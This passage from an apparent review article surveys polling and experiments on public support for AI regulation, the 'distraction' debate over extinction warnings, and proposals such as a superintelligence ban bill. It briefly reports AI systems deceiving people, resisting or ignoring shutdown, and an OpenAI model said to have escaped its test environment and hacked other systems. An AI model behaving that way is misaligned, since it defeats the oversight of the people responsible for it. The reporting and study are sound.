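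Some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement may also have strengthened the relationship between perceived risk and support for bans. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements raised a person's score, so someone who agreed with everything would appear both very afraid and very much in favour of bans. This is less of a problem for the three statements about slowing AI, because one of them opposed regulation. Support for slowing AI had a somewhat weaker but still strong relationship with perceived risk.

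Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. Fear may lead people to support bans, or people who already dislike AI companies may be more willing to believe that AI is dangerous. The Corion experiments came closer to a causal test but didn't settle the question.

### Fear of uncontrollable AI in Germany

In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany on behalf of the government's press office. Forty percent strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30 percent somewhat agreed.

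In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help predict one another. The network also includes the probability of each answer given the answers whose arrows lead to it. Researchers can enter one answer, such as a strong fear of uncontrollable AI, and see how the predicted probabilities of the others change.

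The network includes questions on whether there should be any legal requirements for AI and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Fear of uncontrollable AI was closely related to opinions about strictness. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared this, 48 percent thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

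Fear of losing control of AI was almost unrelated to whether people wanted legal requirements. By the researchers' measure of importance, it accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variance in support for them, compared with 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions about how strict they should be. One reason is that 90 percent of respondents wanted legal requirements, which left little disagreement to explain. People who weren't afraid still wanted laws, perhaps because they expect laws for cars, medicines and most other products.

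The 87.7 percent seems to be the share of what the network can predict, not of all the differences between people. The probabilities in the study imply that a person's level of fear accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in whether they call the rules too weak. Many fearful people considered the rules appropriate, and some calm people wanted stricter ones.

Also, only 23 percent of respondents had heard of the rules they were judging. And some may have taken "uncontrollable" to mean a flood of fake videos that nobody could stop, rather than a machine that pursues its own goals. Among people who strongly agreed that AI will spread more false information, 56 percent strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 19 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

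The arrows don't establish that fear causes demands for stricter rules, either. Cremaschi and colleagues decided beforehand which kinds of answers could influence which others, and believing that the rules are weak could also make people fear losing control. Even so, the German results suggest that fear of losing control may have much more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any.

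### Jobs

In two European surveys, people who expected AI to replace workers in their own occupation tended to be slightly less supportive of AI rules than others. If people supported these rules mainly to protect their jobs, this group should be the most supportive.

*Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) reports a September 2023 survey of 1,430 people in Germany and 1,434 in Spain. When asked whether they supported "much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research", 62.2 percent of respondents in Germany and 63.5 percent in Spain said they did. About one in ten were opposed, and the rest had no preference.

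Respondents also estimated what share of workers in their occupation AI would replace within ten years. The higher their estimate, the less they supported stricter oversight. The standardised coefficient was −0.11 in Germany and −0.07 in Spain, where it was marginally significant. Vesely and Kim suggest that some people may expect safety rules to make businesses trust AI more and adopt it sooner, and that others may want laws that deal directly with job losses and see safety rules as a distraction.

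Other characteristics were about as strongly related to support. Support was higher among people who generally avoid risks, people who are willing to share with others, and people who wait for others to try new inventions first. The predictors together explained 13 percent of the variation in Germany and 10.4 percent in Spain. The surveys had no question about extinction, loss of control or misalignment, so they can't show whether those fears would have explained more.

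People can also expect job losses without fearing them. A retired accountant might predict that AI will replace most accountants and not mind. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. Job fears may therefore increase some people's support for regulation when someone draws attention to them.

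In the United States, worries about jobs seem to compete with worries about control. In a survey described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters leaned toward AI disrupting the economy, rather than AI escaping human control, as their greater worry. Many people have both worries. In an interview published in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, the truck driver worried about losing his job, also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

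### Misuse and distrust of companies

Fear of misuse can lead people to support the same rules as fear of misalignment. Only 33 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac survey feared AI agents more than misuse, but 86 percent supported independent safety standards. So more than half must support the standards without seeing AI agents as the greater danger.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about mandatory standards that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who worried about only one of these would still have chosen the standards, so the answers cannot be used to separate the two fears.

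Bryson Gillette asked about an AI system's own goals. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", which could independently pursue complex goals and work as well as skilled human experts. They then rated several risks as good or bad reasons not to develop it.

| Risk of Expert-level AI | Good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% |
| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% |
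| AI systems coordinating and excluding humans | 63% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% |
| Mass unemployment | 61% |
| Systems improving without human permission | 59% |

Misalignment came first, but by only one point, and all six risks were within five points. Most people accept misalignment as a reason for caution when a pollster names it. They accept unemployment and concentrated power almost as readily, so the ratings don't identify a main cause of support for rules. To find one, researchers could give each group of respondents a description of a system with a different one of these risks, then compare how much regulation each group wanted.

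People who did better on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to accept each of these reasons. For example, 72 percent of high scorers accepted the reason about harmful goals, compared with 56 percent of low scorers. This is some evidence that fear of misalignment doesn't come only from ignorance. However, the quiz included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so anyone who knew that it could had already heard part of the case for worrying.

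Distrust of companies probably adds to support for rules, whatever danger people have in mind. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and only 16 percent in the Gallup survey thought each company should write its own rules. Bullock and colleagues found that, among people who saw the same amount of risk, those who trusted companies more were less supportive of slowing AI. A person who thinks a company would hide a dangerous fault has a reason to want outside inspectors, whether the fault is a misaligned goal or a leak of medical records.

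In the Gallup survey, though, 72 percent of respondents thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent who thought the government should and 37 percent who thought the companies should. Quinnipiac's phrase "independent safety standards" may have attracted people who distrust both business and government. A poll about standards written by a federal agency might find less support.

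### What polls leave out about alignment research

People who support rules don't necessarily support alignment research, which costs money and may take years to produce anything that works. None of these surveys included a question about whether the public should fund it.

The University of Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues covered AI research in general. In October 2025, 61.2 percent of American adults supported research that involves AI, and 52.1 percent supported industry funding for it. Fewer supported federal funding (46.5 percent), and 32.2 percent opposed it. Among Democrats, 54 percent supported federal funding, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. The university, its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute funded the survey.

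A question about "research that involves AI" could refer to using AI to find tumours, building a more powerful chatbot or checking whether a chatbot conceals what it is doing, so someone who supports only the last of these has no clear way to answer. Respondents favoured safety, transparency and accountability as principles to guide AI research, but they may be less willing to pay for them.

Voters responded more negatively to a 2024 question about public money. In Data for Progress' *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation*, three in five opposed spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development. The large sum and the word "taxpayer" may have put some people off. Others may have opposed the spending because they thought it would make AI more powerful, and they might support funding to make AI safer.

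Some of the most popular policies depend on such research. A company can't demonstrate control over AI smarter than humans until somebody works out how to control it and how to test that the method works. The 82 percent who wanted companies to wait for such a demonstration were in effect asking for a scientific result. They may not have thought about who would produce it, or may have expected the companies to pay for the research.

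### Why some people might prefer a ban

Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to separating people who want AI made safe first from people who don't want it at all. Thirty percent of adults thought nobody should ever develop "Superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost every intellectual task. About 34 percent thought developers should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe, and 16 percent favoured developing it under roughly current conditions.

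Alignment research could eventually satisfy the 34 percent, but the 30 percent would object even to a system that passed every test. The survey didn't establish why they would object. One possible reason is a belief that humans and machines are fundamentally different.

A person who believes that machines can never share human aims, because they have no feelings or because people manufactured them, may think that trying to align them is futile. On this view, alignment research would waste money and might be dangerous, since a company could point to a successful test and release a system that only appeared to share human aims. The only safe policy would then be a permanent ban.

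Someone who thinks misalignment comes from badly chosen targets could be just as afraid of AI but reach the opposite conclusion. For example, people could write a better reward for the racing boat. If more advanced systems go wrong in similar ways, research is worth paying for, and a temporary pause could give researchers time to do it.

The argument for a ban also depends on the belief that people can't control something that doesn't share their aims. But people can stop a train with its brakes, even though the train has no aims at all. Some alignment research is about keeping systems correctable, which may not require a machine to care about anyone. A person could therefore firmly believe that humans and machines are fundamentally different and still support research on off switches and monitoring. The counterargument is that a system more capable than its operators might get around any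 controls they built.

Some people object to AI for reasons that no research could address. In the Wisconsin survey, 26.5 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 28.9 percent agreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. People with these views might support a ban even if they expected AI to be perfectly obedient.

A survey could test whether belief in the divide leads people from research to bans. It would first ask people how worried they are that an AI system will pursue aims nobody intended. Next, it would ask how likely scientists are, with enough time and money, to find a way to make advanced AI share human aims and, separately, to find a way to keep it under human control. Respondents would then rate two policies:

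- "The government should spend public money on research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them correctable."
- "Governments should permanently ban AI systems that are more capable than humans, even if scientists find a reliable way to control them."

If people rated the ban and the research separately, they could support both. If the explanation is right, people who think machines can never share human aims should support the ban more, and the research less, than others who are equally worried. If only their doubts about control explain this difference, then whether they think machines can share human aims matters less than their practical judgment about whether controls will work.

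Researchers could add an experiment in which half the respondents read a short account of the racing boat and how its designers could correct its reward. The other half would read an equally alarming account of an AI whose aims are foreign to humans and impossible to change. A difference between the groups in support for research would be much better evidence than a correlation, though the difference might not last beyond the survey.

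### When safety slows development

Support for rules stays high when questions mention slower development. Besides the 86 percent in the Quinnipiac survey and the 80 percent in Gallup's, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that 62 percent of voters preferred strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" even if they slowed innovation. Twenty percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk from AI.

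Slower development is a weak test of commitment, however, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and many would welcome a slowdown. A harder test would ask whether they'd support safety rules that delayed a medical treatment, raised their taxes or took away a free chatbot. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, so a question that made people choose between safety rules and new cures might divide them much more evenly.

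Support for a strict measure can shrink when people have a milder option, as the AI Policy Institute found when it asked voters about local data centres. Fifty-seven percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. Only 38 percent would ban it, and 47 percent would allow it, if its AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements and its operators had to offer protections for workers, such as retraining.

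Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Young voters in this survey were also less concerned about AI than older ones. Other polls have found the reverse, including the Associated Press and NORC survey, in which people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over.

### Rivalry with China

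Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of voters chose stricter rules even when the question raised the risk of China overtaking the United States, a common argument against such rules. Change Research, a polling company, put this choice to 2,702 registered voters in April. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats and independents.

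In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of Americans considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. 80 percent also wanted to maintain safety rules even if that slowed development, so at least 59 percent must have held both views. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't accept the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

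Most Americans consider US leadership in AI at least somewhat important, but fewer than half consider it very important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Similarly, slightly under half of the adults in the Associated Press and NORC survey considered competing with China a very important goal for the government's AI policy, compared with eight in ten for human control.

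Many Americans may not believe that the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent weren't sure. A warning that rules might end America's lead makes little sense to someone who thinks China is already ahead, although that person might be anxious for the United States to catch up.

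These questions also don't describe the consequences of a Chinese lead. A politician arguing against a specific bill would, perhaps with examples of cyberattacks or new weapons, and support might then fall. Supporters of the bill could respond by proposing an agreement that would slow China too. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent of voters supported coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 percent opposed it, a much smaller majority than for domestic rules.

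### A preference that few people vote on

A preference for stricter rules affects elections only if people vote on it, and very few voters rank AI among their most important issues. AI looks more influential when pollsters ask about it directly. Five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Respondents could state this preference without giving anything up, but in an election, a candidate who supports guardrails may disagree with them about taxes or immigration.

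Voters also have weaker opinions about which party to trust on AI than on other issues. In the same poll, 42 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 percent thought Republicans would. Sixteen percent had no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 percent for health care, the economy and the four other issues. When the Associated Press and NORC let people choose neither party, 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more.

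This uncertainty makes it hard even for people who care about AI rules to vote for them. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers to many of the AI Policy Institute's questions. They differed by only five points on the off switch and one point on waiting for proof of control. This agreement could help a bill pass with votes from both parties, but it also gives candidates little reason to campaign on the subject, because it wouldn't set them apart from their opponents.

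Seventy-four percent of voters in the institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. If it does, candidates will have to defend specific laws and their costs, and voters who now support an off switch may disagree about who should pay for it and who should be allowed to use it.

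## Does talk of AI catastrophe change minds or distort policy?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw concern away from harms AI does today, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, became prominent after ChatGPT's release. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite two examples from 2023: an essay in *Scientific American* by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, and a *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some critics add that such talk suits technology companies because it is about what AI might do one day rather than what their products already do. The related worry that misguided fears of AI could waste resources goes back to at least 2016.

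Talk of AI catastrophe could distract individuals, institutions or both from AI's present harms. A reader who has just learned that AI might cause human extinction might care less about a biased hiring program. A parliament might spend months debating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and never discuss bias in hiring programs, even if every member still cares about it. Experiments can test the effect on readers fairly easily, but the effect on parliaments is much harder to establish.

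### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. The second read five about AI's immediate harms, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same kind of prose.

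Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Running many tests produces a few striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this. The last column shows which effects were still statistically significant after the correction.

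| Rating | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
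| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI can cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they slightly increased that concern.

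The drop of 0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis. People who have just read about extinction may find a biased hiring program less serious by comparison. But the drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one statement per category. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

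These experiments measured reactions to one short reading, so they can't rule out a gradual effect from years of alarming news. Participants could also rate two dangers 9 each, whereas newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time and have to choose what to cover or debate. The first two experiments included a ranking task, which is closer to a real choice, but the main test used the ratings. The results are therefore good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but they provide little evidence about newspapers or legislatures.

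### An evening at Harvard

A public talk allows more time for persuasion than a few headlines do. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes answering audience questions.

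Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a survey in which audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range before the event to the 60–80 percent range after it.

The 20-point jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose so much because enough people near the middle moved up by one range.

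Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. Two people are far too few to support this explanation. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and the hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

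The audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They also answered the Harvard question on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. The matched results leave out about half of the roughly 180 attendees.

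The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because of Soares' arguments, and others because they had just spent an hour among worried people or felt that a higher answer was expected. Anonymous voting reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The survey included no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether anyone became less concerned about them.

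Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Almost everyone agreed before the talk, so it could only strengthen most people's existing opinion.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Many people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe don't expect it to affect their own lives. The Budapest students, for example, placed it a century or more away. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make distant risks feel more personal. Their results are relevant to what warnings about AI catastrophe can achieve, although they did not study that risk.

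Their software asks a participant about their life, then uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which a particular event happens to them. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the software suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In a second experiment with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same general subject, and the other used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

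The table shows how much more the personal stories changed people's answers than each alternative did. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk feels close | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The risk feels close | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
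| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed support for policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They also used different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference. In the science experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the subject and hardly changed among the rest.

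AI catastrophe could resemble either case. Most people have thought little about it, as with satellites, but American liberals and conservatives have begun to disagree about it. A personal story about losing control of AI might therefore make the danger feel close without changing what many people want done. Anyone using such a story would need to be careful, because a vivid story can make even an unlikely event feel close.

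### Fear, hope and jobs

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles warned that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, one was more hopeful, and one mixed the two.

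The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Trust in government played a similar role in the AIMS survey. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, perhaps because a pause requires less confidence in regulators than permanent rules do.

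Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study by organisations that want more public pressure for AI rules, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did most to make people want to act, and messages about existential risk did least. A summary of the study, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

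If warnings about extinction move people so little, they are unlikely to crowd out concern about jobs. Some campaigners now use present harms to introduce more distant ones. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The researchers used dials to record participants' reactions to each message. The most effective story began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked others, followed by people misusing AI, AI threatening humans by itself, and finally what governments could do. No group heard the same messages in a different order, so the focus groups can't show whether the order mattered or which part was the most persuasive.

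None of these studies compares warnings about misalignment, where an AI pursues its own goals, with warnings about misuse, where a person uses AI to commit crimes, so it is unknown which affects people more.

Research on calling AI a "tool" or an "agent" has a similar gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that ordinary grammar can suggest a mind. For example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where a speaker would normally be. The review proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose goals and limits come from people. The racing boat would fit this description well. But the review doesn't establish whether such wording affects support for AI rules. The nearest evidence comes from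 the experiments on robots and office assistants, in which describing machines as autonomous made them seem more threatening but had mixed effects on policy views.

### Three rival imaginaries

Warnings about extinction might influence lawmakers even if they leave most readers' priorities unchanged. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three imaginaries, or shared visions of the future, that compete to influence AI policy, using one text to represent each. MIRI's *The Problem* represents existential risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents acceleration, the belief that society should develop AI as fast as possible. A statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms, represents the third.

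| Question | Existential risk (MIRI) | Acceleration (Andreessen) | Present harms (DAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Superintelligence pursues its own aims and destroys humanity | Fear and regulation hold back progress | AI deepens existing injustice |
| What would a good future require? | Survival first | Growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
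| Who should decide? | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that AI affects |
| What should happen now? | A halt or strict limits worldwide | Faster development with few rules | Research led by communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

The three texts also differ on how AI relates to people. Only MIRI describes a conflict between humans and machines, in which superintelligence is a separate agent whose aims conflict with human survival. Andreessen describes AI as something that multiplies human intelligence, and DAIR describes technology as an instrument of whoever has power. In those two texts, the opponents are all human, whether regulators who obstruct inventors or companies that exploit communities.

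Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three imaginaries are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution. They think this narrows the choice of policies, and they favour rules that governments adjust as they learn how AI works in practice. But the charge of determinism seems too strong. A doctor who says that a tumour will be fatal without surgery is not a fatalist, and MIRI's warning is conditional in the same way. The charge fits DAIR least, since DAIR says openly that people can reshape or reject AI.

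Each vision of AI's future has some counterpart in government. The European Union's AI Act mostly concerns present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based oversight on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which reflects concern about the most capable systems. President Trump's later order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute studies both catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, and more familiar ones, such as misuse and bias.

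A resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't prove that one influenced the other. Officials may have chosen computing power as a trigger because it is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviewing the people involved. One text per camp is also too little to describe a whole movement with confidence.

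### Whether warnings steer agendas and money

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) makes a more direct case that talk of catastrophe influences policy. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The warning came from a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that also helped draft California's bill SB 1047. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from future AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

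Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think such efforts use up expertise, regulators' time and money that society needs for current problems. Their examples include the market power of large technology companies, public dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

The speech and the bill show that warnings about extinction reached people in power. Those warnings were a distraction only if they also displaced work on other problems. The European Union passed the AI Act after von der Leyen's speech, and the law still concentrates on present harms. In California, nothing in the account suggests that a bill about discrimination or surveillance failed because legislators were busy with SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues give no figures for how much money or staff time moved from one kind of problem to the other.

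They also say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead treat Andreessen as one of that agenda's leading opponents, which fits much better with his manifesto attacking people who worry about AI. Critics of catastrophe talk and supporters of rapid development may both oppose a law like SB 1047, but for nearly opposite reasons.

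Bareis and colleagues make a stronger case when they examine the research itself. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many present humans and machines as competitors, an idea they trace to Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Many of the papers also link loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, and few consider who owns AI systems or what infrastructure they need. The idea of rivalry is therefore common in academic writing about the danger as well as in films. But the review does not refute the technical argument for misalignment, which requires neither consciousness nor rivalry.

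People who think the risk is real reply to the distraction hypothesis that time spent on a danger is a distraction only if the danger doesn't deserve it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely result of the current path. If he is right, the time a parliament spends on superintelligence is justified, but if the chance is close to zero, the critics are right to object. Much of the argument about distraction is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, which surveys of readers can't determine.

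Another reply is that the two kinds of harm often call for the same measures. Independent testing can find discrimination as well as hidden aims, and a company liable for damage has a reason to prevent both. The argument is weaker for other measures, such as a limit on computing power, which does nothing for someone wrongly refused a loan by a small, old program.

The evidence has also changed since Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024. The OpenAI incident that Engagious used in its focus groups involved a real system, which makes it harder to dismiss every warning about loss of control as speculation. A critic could still answer that it was a company's security failure and that ordinary corporate regulation is the right response.

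### Keeping humans in charge

Some campaigners use a slogan that covers both kinds of harm. In March 2026, a coalition that met in New Orleans issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose first theme is "Keeping Humans in Charge". According to Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the declaration's supporters include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, trade unions, religious groups and computer scientists who warn of catastrophe, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute, which published the announcement, was spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign.

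The declaration contains 33 principles, some about superintelligence and others about harm to children, concentrated power and labels for chatbots. At least within this coalition, concern about catastrophe did not replace concern about present problems. The declaration's first theme, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for off switches and for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

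"Humans in charge" works well as a political frame because people can accept it for different reasons. A trade unionist may think of a manager who replaces staff with software, a parent may think of a chatbot that a child confides in, and an alignment researcher may think of a system that resists shutdown. The phrase unites them by placing all humans on one side and AI on the other. The declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI, which would blur that division.

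In a poll on the principles, 83 percent of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Like the guaranteed off switch in the AI Policy Institute's survey, this principle is easy to support because respondents don't have to give anything up for it. It also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it, which may be why the declaration adds a separate theme about concentrated power.

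Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew on talk of AI catastrophe in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which they introduced on September 23, 2026. About a week earlier, Sanders had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

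The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out what the bill would do:

- Ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models.
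- Have the agency watch for dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and supervise their removal.
- Commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

The bill's first definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition depends on the system's goals, so the ban would apply even to an AI whose goals matched its users' perfectly. In this respect the bill goes further than the declaration, which would lift its ban if scientists and the public were satisfied. The first definition could also be disputed in court, because AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and lawyers would have to argue about how many make a "broad range".

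The bill is weak evidence that concern about catastrophe has displaced concern about other AI dangers, even though its summary does not mention discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder AI rules and has passed little on any AI danger. The bill's supporters also include people who build the technology, among them Scholz and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, so at least some of the companies' staff are not trying to direct attention elsewhere.

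### An argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies began using the same frame against one another. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars crash less often than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

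Other executives had been publicly rejecting such ideas without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged a Harvard audience to reject what Ball called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over more and more of the running of companies and governments. Ball adapted the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball argued that people in the industry don't necessarily consider this future good but share "the intuition that it is inevitable", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

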